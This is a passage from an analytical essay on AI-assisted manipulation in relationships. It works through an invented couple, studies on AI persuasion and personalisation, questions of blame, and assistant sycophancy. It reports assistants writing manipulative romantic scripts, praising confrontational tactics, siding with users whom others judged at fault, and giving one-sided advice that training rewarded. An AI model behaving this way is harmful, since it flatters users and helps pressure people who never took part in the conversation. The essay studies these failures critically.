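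The stronger person in a relationship can also be the one who manipulates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions gaslighting and "negging", which means making someone feel bad about herself so that she will seek approval, and notes that both can leave a person more open to further manipulation. A tactic that looks minor on its own may be part of a pattern in which one partner gradually loses the confidence to disagree. Yet outsiders can be too quick to see such a pattern. Sarah Skwire criticised two economists who thought that poor consumers must be victims of manipulation, arguing that the economists showed contempt for choices they would not have made themselves. Similarly, if Ben agrees to take in his mother-in-law, his friends may conclude that Ana manipulated him when he has only changed his mind.

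## When choosing words for their effect becomes manipulation

People choose their words partly for effect when they have something difficult to ask, and Ana would do so without any AI. She might compare "my mother needs us" with "I want my mother here" and pick the one she expects Ben to respond to better. That alone isn't manipulation, because otherwise nearly every careful conversation in a marriage would count.

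Optimising a message means writing several versions, scoring each by a single result, and keeping the highest-scoring one. People rarely do this on their own. Ana thinks of a few ways to raise the subject, then drops one because it is untrue and another because she would be ashamed to say it, so she isn't choosing only by what would get a yes. If she asks an assistant for the message most likely to make Ben agree, her other concerns no longer affect the choice unless she or the developer adds them to the criteria.

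### Two goals for the same message

Ana asked how she could get Ben to agree. She might want the message most likely to get a yes, or the one that best lets him decide on true and relevant grounds. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) defines rational persuasion as providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, which is a usable description of such grounds. The two goals differ most when Ben refuses. If he understands the situation and still says no, Ana has met the second goal but not the first.

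The table shows the chance that each of her five approaches gets a yes. All the numbers are invented. The last column also assumes a 0.35 chance that Ben would agree if he knew everything relevant and nobody was pressuring him.

| Approach | Chance of a yes | Least chance of a yes he would not have given if informed and unpressured |
|---|---|---|
| A: explains and asks | 0.30 | 0 |
| B: gentler, when he is rested | 0.40 | 0.05 |
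| C: guilt about his father | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| D: false story about her brother | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| E: nightly reminders, coldness | 0.55 | 0.20 |

The last column is calculated by subtraction. Ben says yes to D 65 times in 100, but he would agree only 35 times if he were informed and unpressured, so at least 30 of those yeses are ones he would not otherwise have given.

If all Ana wants is a yes, she should send D. The developer could forbid the assistant to lie, but then the most effective remaining option is C. If the developer also forbids appeals to guilt, it is E, and if nagging and coldness are forbidden too, it is B. This list has only five options, but an assistant that can write two hundred variants will find many that fall between E and B in effectiveness and that nobody has thought to forbid.

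If Ana wants Ben to decide for good reasons, she should choose A or B. She can't use the invented numbers to choose between them, because A is five points below 0.35 and B is five points above it. As before, the choice depends on why the gentle tone works.

Ana can't look up the 0.35. She will know by bedtime whether Ben said yes, but she may never find out whether he said it for good reasons. This is a practical reason why optimising drifts towards the first goal.

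She can still want a yes. She could set aside every message that would mislead or pressure Ben, then send whichever of the rest is most likely to work, which is B. That way, she uses her wish for a yes only to choose between messages that already inform him. This works only if she judges the whole message, including what it leaves out. A hundred drafts could all be free of false statements, and the most effective might be one that leaves out that her mother smokes.

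### The argument from optimisation

So far the objection to optimising is that it tends to select bad methods. A stronger argument says that selecting messages purely for a yes is itself manipulative, whichever message wins:

1. The assistant keeps whichever message is most likely to get a yes.
2. The message most likely to get a yes is often not the one that shows Ben the best reasons.
3. So if a message that showed him no reasons at all had scored highest, the assistant would have kept that one. The method is indifferent to his reasons.
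4. Influencing someone by a method that is indifferent to their reasons is manipulation.
5. So choosing messages in this way is manipulation, even when the winner happens to be honest.

Because the assistant chooses words for their effect, whether they give Ben good reasons plays no part in the choice. This affects Ben only when the most effective words differ from those that would give him good reasons.

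Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, makes a similar argument using an example from web design. Some software shows visitors different versions of a page and automatically adopts the one that sells most. That version may contain tricks that the site's owner never intended and would not have thought of. Klenk thinks the owner may still be acting manipulatively, because he wanted the page to sell and did not care how it did so.

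Whether the most persuasive words also give good reasons is partly an empirical question, and the best evidence on it comes from politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 AI models and rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after. The researchers instructed the models to use one of eight strategies. The most persuasive was to supply facts and evidence, which worked 27% better than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Some more psychological strategies, such as recasting the issue in moral terms, did worse than the plain instruction. So persuasiveness and good reasons went together more than they do in the invented numbers for C and D.

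Accuracy fell, though. In one experiment that closely matched what the argument describes, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With openly available models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that if a developer combined everything that increased persuasion, the effect of a conversation would rise from an average of 9.4 points to 15.9, and the share of inaccurate claims from 16% to about 30%.

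The models probably didn't win by lying. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. This fits the argument from optimisation rather well, since nobody was selecting for either truth or falsehood.

The weakest step is Klenk's claim that indifference is enough for manipulation, which people who think a manipulator must intend to lead someone astray will reject. Marcia Baron takes a middle position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks a person can manipulate by aiming to get someone to do what she wants while being reckless about how. That would cover Ana if she sent the assistant's top choice without checking whether it was fair. But if the assistant's top choice is A, her honest explanation still counts as manipulation under this argument,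 a result that already looked too strict. Klenk concedes that his account risks classifying all generative AI as manipulative, which would make the label useless.

The weaker conclusion does not need that step. Choosing words only to get a yes will lead to guilt, pressure and falsehood whenever they work best, and at least some of these are wrong on nearly every account of manipulation. An employer who pays debt collectors by the amount they recover, and never asks how they recovered it, should expect some of them to frighten people. The employer is at fault for this arrangement even if the current collectors are polite. The weaker conclusion is more convincing, and it is enough to show that "whatever gets a yes" is a bad instruction.

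Both conclusions imply that reading the finished message is not enough to tell whether it is manipulative. Klenk notes that a sentence like "you promised to give it to me!" can belong to a guilt trip or to an innocent conversation. He suggests comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced if the aim had been to reveal reasons, and treating a difference as a sign of manipulation. Ana can do a rough version of this by asking the assistant for one message written to get a yes and another written to reveal reasons. If only the second includes the sentence about her mother's smoking, the omission from the first is a sign of manipulation.

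### Tact, timing, soft openings and rehearsal

Tactful people also choose words for their effect, and they reject honest sentences that would hurt. Whether the choice is tactful or manipulative depends on the effect they want. Ana is being tactful if she softens a complaint so that Ben can listen without getting defensive, but manipulative if she softens it so that he won't notice she is complaining. A useful test is whether she would keep the wording if she learned that it helped him understand her but made him slightly more likely to refuse what she wants.

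The same test applies to timing. Waiting until Ben has slept is fine, but waiting until he has had three glasses of wine would fail. So would raising the matter ten minutes before her mother arrives for lunch, when he has no time to answer.

Soft openings usually aren't manipulative. If Ana begins with "I know you've said no twice, and I'd like to understand why", she makes a yes more likely and also invites his reasons. But the same sentence would be dishonest if she wanted his reasons only to find the weakest one.

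Ana cannot avoid framing altogether, but that does not entitle her to use whichever framing is most effective. Her mother could help with the mortgage and might also stay for ten years, and Ana has to mention one of these first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of doctors, whose patients seem readier to accept an operation described as having a 90% survival rate than a 10% death rate. Its answer is that a man in a packed subway car cannot help bumping into people, but he is still not entitled to bump a rival for the same job out of the door. Ana can tell Ben both facts, and then the order matters less.

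Rehearsal is mostly harmless. People practise hard conversations so as not to cry or forget what they want to say, and this helps the other person too. It is different if Ana has the assistant play her husband, Ben, and tries one opening after another until it agrees. She is then choosing whatever works on a model of him, even though every word she later says to him may be her own.

This test relies on people being honest about their motives, which they often aren't. It is easier to apply when they use the assistant, because someone can look at what they asked it to achieve.

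### Old messages, many drafts and advice after every reply

Ana has always known what works on Ben. If she gives the assistant ten years of their messages, it can look for every time he went from no to yes and check what came just before. It may find that he gives way whenever she mentions how tired she is, which neither of them had realised. But the same messages could also serve the better goal, because they may contain Ben's actual reasons for the two refusals, which may differ from the ones Ana remembers.

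The number of drafts matters because the best of many is usually better than the best of a few. Suppose the drafts' chances of success follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, another invented figure. The best of 12 drafts will beat the average draft by about 8 points, and the best of 100 by about 12.5. This assumes the assistant can tell which draft is best. If its predictions correlate with the real results at only 0.4, the gains shrink to 0.4 of their size, or roughly 3 and 5 points.

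The correlation of 0.4 is based on *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), in which four AI models predicted how far a person's belief would move in a conversation with an AI. Their predictions correlated with the actual changes at between 0.38 and 0.46. Those models had the whole conversation to work from, and predicting how Ben will react to a message he has not yet seen should be harder. The gain Hackenburg and colleagues measured from choosing among drafts was also modest, averaging 0.63 points for commercial models.

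Screening drafts with an automated manipulation filter would be a poor way for the assistant to find the ones that move people most. Shen and colleagues compared scores from existing automated methods of detecting manipulation and persuasion with how much people's beliefs changed. Only one score, a general rating of persuasiveness, was significantly related to the size of the change, and the correlation was just 0.137. They note that these methods may still be good at spotting manipulative language, which is a different task from predicting belief change.

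Advice after every reply probably makes the most difference. In the political experiments, a conversation with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, presumably in part because the AI could respond to what people said. An assistant that reads each of Ben's replies can similarly help Ana respond to what he says. It can also tell her when to send each message, as in the timed romantic scripts that researchers have found in real chats.

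Suppose Ben writes that he would have nowhere in the house to be alone. An assistant trying to get him to agree will treat this as an obstacle and suggest a way around it, such as offering to clear out the garage. That may be a good idea, but if he turns it down and the assistant keeps proposing alternatives, it is treating his reasons as information about what to try next. An assistant trying to help him decide well must be able to tell Ana that he is right about the space. If nothing Ben could write would lead the assistant to say that, he isn't really taking part in a discussion.

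### Experiments on messages fitted to the person

Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran the largest test, found little support for the common assumption that AI persuasion becomes powerful when the AI knows its target. They tried three ways of personalising the conversations, giving the models a participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it, and in some versions also nine facts such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points, and no method in any of the studies added more than one point. An average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so personal data contributed about a twentieth of the effect.

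*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) calls the findings on personalisation conflicting. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports that GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponents, while other large studies found that tailoring messages to people added little to a strong generic prompt. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, in which ChatGPT messages matched to people's psychological profiles had significantly more influence than unmatched ones, including on how much people were willing to pay or donate.

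Part of the conflict may come from how well the message fits the person receiving it. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared donation appeals written by people and by AI. Personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of its two studies, while appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. An assistant that misjudges Ben from Ana's description could therefore hurt her case more than one that knows nothing about him.

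The experiment by Shen and colleagues is closer to everyday advice. In it, 1,035 people in the US and UK discussed a practical question with GPT-4o on one of five topics, including relationships. Some participants got an assistant with a hidden aim, and some got one that used their personal profile. Where the hidden aim was harmful, participants had about twice the odds of moving towards the belief it favoured. The paper does not report whether the profile made the assistant more persuasive. With access to people's profiles, GPT-4o became very slightly worse at predicting who would change their mind, while DeepSeek improved.

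Results from paid conversations may also overstate what happens in ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some had a version that quietly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Their opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much. One reason for the small effect was that 40% of the people with the quietly persuasive version never encountered the topic. The experiment did not test personalisation.

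### Why couples may be different

None of these experiments tested whether one partner or relative could persuade another, so they offer only indirect evidence about Ben. The lack of opportunity that Velez and colleagues found would hardly protect him, because Ana can bring up her mother whenever she likes and he cannot end the conversation by closing a window on a screen.

The researchers also used very little personal data. Nine facts and a short written opinion are less than Ana knew about Ben after their second date. The half-point gain they found from personalisation may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of an assistant that has read Ben's messages since 2016. Ana can also be cold at breakfast or mention the night his father died, which no chatbot in these studies could do to a stranger.

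But the method that worked best in politics should work less well at home. The models did well by producing many facts about policies that many participants had probably not thought much about. Ben knows his house and his mother-in-law much better than any AI does, and he knows how Ana writes. In the chatbot experiment, people who used the persuasive version were slightly more likely to feel that it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. Ben might notice the persuasion sooner than they did, and he would have more reason to mind.

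The outcomes also differ. A participant only has to move a slider, and in one of the political experiments only 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. Ben would have to keep agreeing for years while Ana's mother lives in the spare room, and he can change his mind. A message that wins his agreement on Saturday could easily leave Ana worse off by Christmas than an honest refusal would have.

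My best guess is that facts matter less between partners and guilt and pressure matter more, but nobody has measured this. Researchers would have to help some people influence their partners without the partners knowing, and it is difficult to see how the partners could consent to that.

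## Who is manipulating: the user, the assistant or its developer

Suppose Ana asks an AI assistant to help her write a message to Ben, who doesn't want to take in her mother. The assistant writes a sentence that plays on Ben's guilt about his father. Ben changes his mind, then finds out that the assistant helped with the message. Ana can say that she didn't write that sentence. The assistant wrote it because she asked for help, and the developer knew nothing about Ben.

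Whoever manipulated Ben is usually answerable to him, which means owing him an explanation and some effort to put things right. But sometimes someone else is answerable instead. When a small child breaks a neighbour's window, for example, the parent has to deal with the neighbour.

The user, Ana, is usually the manipulator. The developer can share the blame if it should have foreseen and prevented the help its assistant gave her. When nobody meant to manipulate Ben, it is harder to say whether he was manipulated.

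### Manipulating someone without meaning to

People can manipulate others without thinking of it as manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marcia Baron holds that pursuing an aim recklessly is enough to count as manipulation, and that the manipulator need not be aware of having that aim.

Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who buys extravagant presents for relatives she thinks pay her too little attention. The presents make them feel guilty, though Joan does not consciously intend that. Manne thinks Joan is still manipulating them, and that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to.

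People call small children manipulative before they can form complicated plans, and they say the same of adults who manipulate others out of habit. So Joan may be manipulative even if she has no conscious plan, though someone who thinks manipulation requires one could deny it. Joan's motive would also show in what satisfies her. If her relatives loved the presents but still didn't visit, and she responded with bigger presents, it would be hard to believe that she only wanted to please them.

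Joan has a motive, even if she can't see it, but an AI assistant may have none. Pepp, Sterken and colleagues, in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), read Manne as tentatively agreeing with Baron that a manipulator must have some such motive, conscious or not.

### Whether a machine can manipulate

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether machines can have intentions. Current assistants often write out a plan before answering, and the plan may include an aim such as getting Ben to agree. Philosophers who think that intentions require real beliefs and desires will not accept such a plan as proof of intention.

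Defining manipulation by a certain kind of effect, whether or not anyone intended it, would avoid the dispute but would cover too many cases. Pepp and colleagues imagine Daniel, who has just left a destructive relationship built on drinking. In a shop he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, which makes him want to buy alcohol. The stranger has changed Daniel's desires for the worse without manipulating him.

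Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a post about the same chapter, addresses this problem by counting an influence that tends to bypass people's rational decision-making as manipulation only if that tendency is part of the reason the influence is there. In the post's example, an Instagram engineer builds an algorithm to suggest interesting videos, but it ends up showing people extremist propaganda because they find it hard to stop watching. The engineer never intended this, but the effect on viewers explains why the algorithm shows the videos. The effect on Daniel, by contrast, does not explain why the stranger has that face.

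This is the best case for calling a machine a manipulator, but it has an odd result for relationship coaching. Developers train assistants partly on users' ratings. If the assistant offers Ana a guilt-inducing sentence because users have liked such sentences, it does so because of their effect on users, not on people like Ben. So the assistant might be manipulating Ana without manipulating Ben, even though he is the one who ends up feeling guilty. The answer changes if Ana asks for whatever will make him agree, because the assistant then picks the sentence for its likely effect on him. It would also change if users gave high ratings mainly after a message had worked.

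Others say that manipulation in the full sense requires intent, and use a weaker description for machines. Pepp and colleagues consider using the word loosely, as when people say that a crime scene "suggests" something. Sven Nyholm, in the same book, writes of "manipulation-like" influence. A robot can show the facial expression of an emotion without feeling it, and it can similarly do some of what human manipulators do without the kind of agency that would make it blameworthy. Both descriptions are reasonable, but Ben can't use either to work out whom to complain to.

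Nyholm also suggests that people and machines can manipulate as a team. A military robot may operate alone for a while, but people designed it, monitor it and decide whether to keep using it for their goals. The idea fits his examples of Facebook and Uber well, because in each case one company has the goal and runs the technology. In coaching, Ana has the goal and the developer runs the technology, so calling them a team doesn't settle what each is responsible for.

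Klenk can extend his indifference account to machines by asking whether a system's method of influence is there to show people reasons, regardless of what anyone intended. In 2024 he treated generative AI trained for effective influence as mostly a future possibility. Training an assistant to win users' approval already comes close to that, though such an assistant influences its users most directly.

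In earlier work, Klenk separates being manipulated from having a manipulator. He proposes that someone's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. Othello's situation would have been just as bad if Iago had been a cyborg. If a bad dream had made Othello suspicious, killing his wife would still have been wrong and tragic, but nobody would say he had been manipulated. Klenk's account would let Ben complain without first proving that software has intentions. Ben would still have to identify the injustice, which is difficult if everyone involved took reasonable care.

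The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another option, which is to call an algorithm manipulative when its designer did not take enough care to prevent manipulation. This identifies someone who can fix the problem, but "manipulator" seems the wrong word for that person. An engineer whose carelessness makes a car's brakes fail is to blame for the crash, but she didn't run anyone over. Likewise, a developer's carelessness is a better reason to hold the developer responsible for what happened to Ben than to say the developer manipulated him.

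*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) also defines manipulation without requiring intent. Tarsney calls a statement manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and he argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people ordinarily apply to each other. A developer could use such a definition to test drafts before anyone sends them. It is less useful for judging Ana, because it leaves out what she knew and wanted.

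### Four cases

In the table, someone is "only used" if the manipulation passes through them without their choosing it.

| Case | Who manipulates Ben | Who is only used | Who is answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana asks for a manipulative tactic | Ana | The assistant | Ana, and the developer if it should have prevented the help |
| Ana asks in good faith and sends a manipulative message without realising | Nobody, unless she was reckless | Ana and the assistant | Ana for sending it, the developer for a careless design |
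| Ana misleads the assistant about Ben | Ana | The assistant | Ana, almost entirely |
| The assistant tries to please Ana, and nobody intends the result | Ana, if she pressures him; otherwise nobody | Ana, in part | Mainly the developer, and Ana for what she does |

**Ana asks for a tactic.** Suppose Ana writes that Ben always gives in when she mentions his father's death, and asks for a message that uses this. She chose the aim and the method, so she is manipulating him, just as if she had written the message herself. Criminal law treats more serious wrongs similarly. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a user who prompts an AI agent to commit a crime meets both the act and intent requirements, and is liable.

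Ana might instead ask only how to get Ben to agree, and the assistant might suggest making him feel guilty. If a friend had suggested this, the friend would deserve much of the blame. When an assistant suggests it, nobody bears that share of the blame, unless the developer should have prevented such suggestions. Ana is still at fault, because she can see what the message does and sends it anyway.

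**Ana acts in good faith.** Suppose she asks for help explaining how worried she is, and the assistant's draft includes "I know you couldn't bear to let another parent down." She finds this touching and doesn't notice the accusation. On the trickery account, she isn't manipulating Ben, because she isn't trying to make him feel anything she thinks is undeserved. Baron would ask whether she was reckless. She might be if she sent the message without reading it, but not if she read it once and missed the implication.

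Ana still bears some responsibility. She sent the message under her own name, and she knows far more about Ben's father than the assistant does. If Ben tells her that the sentence was cruel, she can explain that the AI wrote it, but that isn't an apology. She is much like someone who passed on a false rumour in good faith and ought to correct it on learning the truth.

Some users feel that the assistant has used them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and describes a group of about 50 cases in which users had sent messages that the AI drafted or coached to romantic interests, relatives and former partners. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "you made me do stupid things". The second complaint is only partly fair, since the users chose to send the messages. The study couldn't show whether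 the recipients felt manipulated, because it only had the users' side.

**Ana misleads the assistant.** Suppose she falsely tells it that her brother has refused to help their mother, and asks for an honest, heartfelt message to Ben. The assistant writes a draft that is fine given what it was told, but Ana knows it will deceive Ben.

Joel Rudinow described a malingerer who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward. He fools a police officer into thinking he is about to kill himself, and the officer takes him to the ward and asks for him to be admitted. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules require her to admit anyone a police officer brings in on those grounds. The malingerer has manipulated the officer by giving him a false belief, and the psychiatrist by using the officer and the rules to leave her no choice.

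Like the malingerer, Ana gets an honest-looking result from an intermediary that has the wrong facts. The assistant is in the same position as the officer, whose case shows that an intermediary can pass on a manipulation without being a manipulator.

But the officer goes to the psychiatrist himself and vouches for the story, and the trick works because of his position. The assistant only gives the words back to Ana, who then tells Ben the lie herself, so it makes the lie more skillful but lends it no authority. The comparison works better if Ana shows Ben the chat as proof that he is being unreasonable, like the teenagers who collect "receipts" against their parents. The assistant's apparent neutrality then makes her claim more credible, as the officer's position did for the malingerer's story.

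Ben also differs from the psychiatrist, who has to comply even though she isn't fooled. He is fooled but free to refuse. The assistant can resemble the psychiatrist more than Ben does. If its rules allow tougher advice to people in abusive relationships, Ana could call Ben abusive to get it. The officer can be angry that someone made a fool of him, but as far as anyone can tell, the assistant has no such grievance. The main person with a complaint against Ana is Ben.

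The developer bears little responsibility here. An assistant can't phone Ana's brother to check her account, and requiring proof of every family story would make the product useless. The developer would be more responsible if Ana had contradicted herself in the same chat and the assistant had ignored it.

**The assistant tries to please.** This time Ana asks whether she is being unreasonable, rather than asking for a tactic. The assistant tells her that Ben is being controlling and that she should withdraw until he takes her needs seriously. She believes this and is cold to him for three weeks. She thinks she is setting a healthy boundary, but Ben is getting approach E.

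Training can reward one-sided advice without anyone intending it, even when the developer is trying to avoid it. Developers often train an assistant with a preference model, which scores possible replies by how much people would like them. Sharma and colleagues measured how likely conversations were to distort users' beliefs, values or actions, and found that users gave the riskier ones a thumbs-up more often than average. Even a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes scored the riskier reply higher.

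Ana is in the police officer's position, acting sincerely on a false picture that someone or something else gave her, except that there is no malingerer behind her. Her coldness is still manipulation on the pressure account, but not on the trickery account if she really thinks her wish deserves that much weight. Ben would probably agree with the pressure account, though he might be less angry with her if he knew what had led her to act coldly.

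The developer is more responsible than Ana for the bad advice. It chose what to reward, and it can compare thousands of conversations, while she sees only her own. But she lives with Ben and can see how unhappy he is, so her excuse gets weaker every week. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (2026) asks whether users may be partly complicit in their own deception, and concedes that the idea can seem harsh. That criticism would be fair if Ana had repeated her question until the assistant agreed with her. But it would not excuse anyone for how Ben was treated, since he was never in the conversation.

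### The friend, the ghostwriter and the self-help book

Lepora and Goodin's *On complicity and compromise* (2017) defines complicity as contributing to someone else's wrongdoing. People who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, since each is fully responsible for it. Someone who only forgives a wrong after it is over may be less than complicit, because they didn't help to bring it about. Lepora and Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) requires, at minimum, that the contribution be voluntary and not accidental, and that the contributor know about it or be at fault for not knowing. The contributor need not share the wrongdoer's purpose.

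This matters for developers, who could otherwise say that they never wanted anyone to manipulate a husband. It is also a reason not to call every failure complicity. If Ana acts in good faith and does nothing wrong, the developer has no wrongdoing to be complicit in, and any fault must be the developer's own negligence.

Joseph Reagle's summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their measure of blame as a formula:

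blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A person's responsibility depends on whether they acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing, and knew the act was wrong. How much they contributed depends on things like how essential their help was, how close it was to the final act, whether it could be undone, and who made the plan.

Suppose Ana wants to send Ben the false story about her brother, and sending it has a badness of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 (all the numbers here are invented). A friend who knows the story is false drafts the text and also wants Ana to win. If the friend's responsibility is 1, contribution 0.5 and shared purpose 0.5, the friend's blame is 0.6 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.8. A paid ghostwriter who knows and contributes as much but doesn't care who wins gets 0.6 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.3. A self-help writer who recommends white lies knows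 nothing about Ana and contributes much less. If that writer's responsibility is 0.3 and contribution 0.1, the blame is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1, or about 0.02.

The second half of the formula ignores contribution, so a friend who wanted Ana to win but did nothing would still get 0.5. Lepora and Goodin avoid this problem by holding that someone who contributes nothing isn't complicit at all, so one has to check for a contribution before applying the formula.

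Like the ghostwriter, the assistant writes for one particular reader, and like the friend, it can suggest the plan. But its developer knows as little about Ana as the book's author does. If the developer should have known that its assistant would help with such lies, the developer might have the author's responsibility of 0.3 and the ghostwriter's contribution of 0.5, which gives 0.09. That is small for one message. But if blame can be added up in this way, nine such messages would roughly equal the friend's 0.8, and a popular assistant writes far more than nine.

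A developer can also study how people use its assistant and change it after release, whereas a printed book stays the same. This makes ignorance a weaker excuse over time. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which develops Claude, and their study describes conversations in which Claude supplied romantic scripts that included "psychological manipulation tactics". After such a finding, a developer can't plausibly claim to be unaware that its assistant can do this.

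A developer's blame also depends on how specialised its product is. In Reagle's examples, a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm contributes to later harms but may not be to blame, while consultants who customise and install a database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are full partners in the wrong. The developer of a general assistant is closer to the researcher. A company selling an app that promises to bring back any ex and supplies scripts for making them jealous would be closer to the consultants.

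Encouragement can be wrong even if Ana never sends anything. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* reports that under common law, accessories usually become liable only if the crime goes ahead, but someone who encouraged the crime can be liable even if it doesn't. Few family manipulations are crimes, but the moral point applies to them too. A friend who says "make him suffer" has wronged Ben a little even if Ana ignores the advice. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which the AI also encouraged users, praising their confrontational tactics against relatives and others with phrases like "kill shot".

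### Is the assistant only a tool?

Nyholm compares the view that technologies are only tools to the slogan "guns don't kill people, people do". The view has some support here, because Ana decides whether to ask, which draft to keep and whether to send it. Nobody can usefully punish the assistant, and it can't make amends to Ben. If "only a tool" means that the assistant isn't to blame, the view remains sensible unless someone shows that such systems can understand and answer for what they do.

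People often make the stronger claim that the user alone explains what happened. We can test this by changing the tool and keeping the user's intentions the same. Ben gets the same letter whichever pen Ana uses, but if she asks two assistants the same honest question, one may suggest asking him what worries him and the other may suggest being cold to him for three weeks. Her intentions are the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference, though the developers' choices may.

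The claim that the assistant is only a tool is false when a user asks it for advice in good faith, and nearly true when the user dictates a lie and asks only for better grammar. Most requests fall in between, and the claim becomes less convincing as the assistant supplies more of the strategy.

The developer's blame does not reduce Ana's, and she owes Ben the same apology whether or not the developer was careless. Lepora and Goodin argue that people who commit a wrong together each bear full responsibility, rather than dividing a fixed amount of blame between them. There is also no reason to think that a contributor's blame reduces the main wrongdoer's.

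Ben is much less likely to get anything from the developer. He isn't its customer, he may not know which assistant Ana used, and the evidence is in her account. The developer can help people in his position most before the message is written, by changing what the assistant will suggest.

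## How an assistant that hears one side influences the user

Suppose Ana asks the assistant whether Ben is being selfish. She doesn't lie, but she gives her mother's loneliness three paragraphs and Ben's reasons half a sentence. The assistant replies that her frustration makes sense and that Ben seems unwilling to put family first. Ana is now surer of her position. When she raises the subject that evening, Ben has to argue against a conclusion she reached without him, and he can't correct what she told the assistant.

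Researchers have measured how often assistants agree with users and, to some extent, how this affects them. They know much less about what happens to people like Ben.

### How often assistants take the user's side

Early research on sycophancy mostly tested whether a model would agree with a false statement. *ELEPHANT* (2025) introduced the concept of social sycophancy, which means protecting the user's "face", or desired self-image, more than the situation warrants. A model can do this while contradicting the user, as when someone writes that they think they did something wrong and the model replies that they did what was right for them.

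*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models explicitly approved of what the user had done, as a share of all replies that explicitly approved or disapproved. On average, the models approved 49% more often than people did.

The most relevant part of the test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The Decoder quotes an example in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply said that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

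The Reddit readers had also heard only one side. People's own accounts often contain enough to show where they went wrong, so an assistant that hears one side doesn't have to take that side.

More recent models still have the problem. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 1,000 disputes, each told once from either side. In one dispute, a 15-year-old is angry that her mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and in the mother's version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go out. The example answers tell each of them that she wasn't in the wrong. DeepSeek sided with both people in 43% of disputes through its consumer app and in 82% through the interface meant for software developers.

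The apps were generally more sycophantic than the developer interfaces, though DeepSeek was an exception. Most sycophancy research uses developer interfaces, so it may understate the sycophancy that ordinary users encounter. The test for taking both sides was rather harsh, though, because the models could answer only "guilty" or "not guilty", and in some family quarrels neither person has done much wrong.

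Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude was sycophantic in 25% of real conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of all conversations in which people asked for guidance. Common forms included agreeing outright that the other person was in the wrong and helping users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. An automated grader produced these rates. The 25% is lower than the Reddit figure, but the two aren't comparable, because many of Claude's users presumably had done nothing wrong.

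Users can also argue an assistant into agreeing. They pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, more than in other areas. Across all guidance conversations, the sycophancy rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Some users criticised Claude's first assessment, while others supplied a lot of one-sided detail. If the assistant tells Ana that Ben may have a point, and she replies with six more examples of his selfishness, it may then agree with her even though her evidence is no better.

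Even a neutral follow-up question may make an assistant more likely to accept the user's premises. Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Sweet Talkers*, asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash for romantic advice and then followed up with questions such as "Are you sure?" The second replies accepted the user's premises more often than the first. This evidence is weaker because the replies were very short and the automated ratings of whether a reply accepted a premise sometimes differed widely from human ratings.

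Developers can reduce the problem. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented relationship conversations that included the kinds of pushback that had led earlier models to be sycophantic. When its researchers had the new model continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, its sycophancy rate for relationship guidance was half that of Opus 4.6. The researchers can't say how much of the improvement came from this training, since other things changed between the two models.

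### What agreement does to the user

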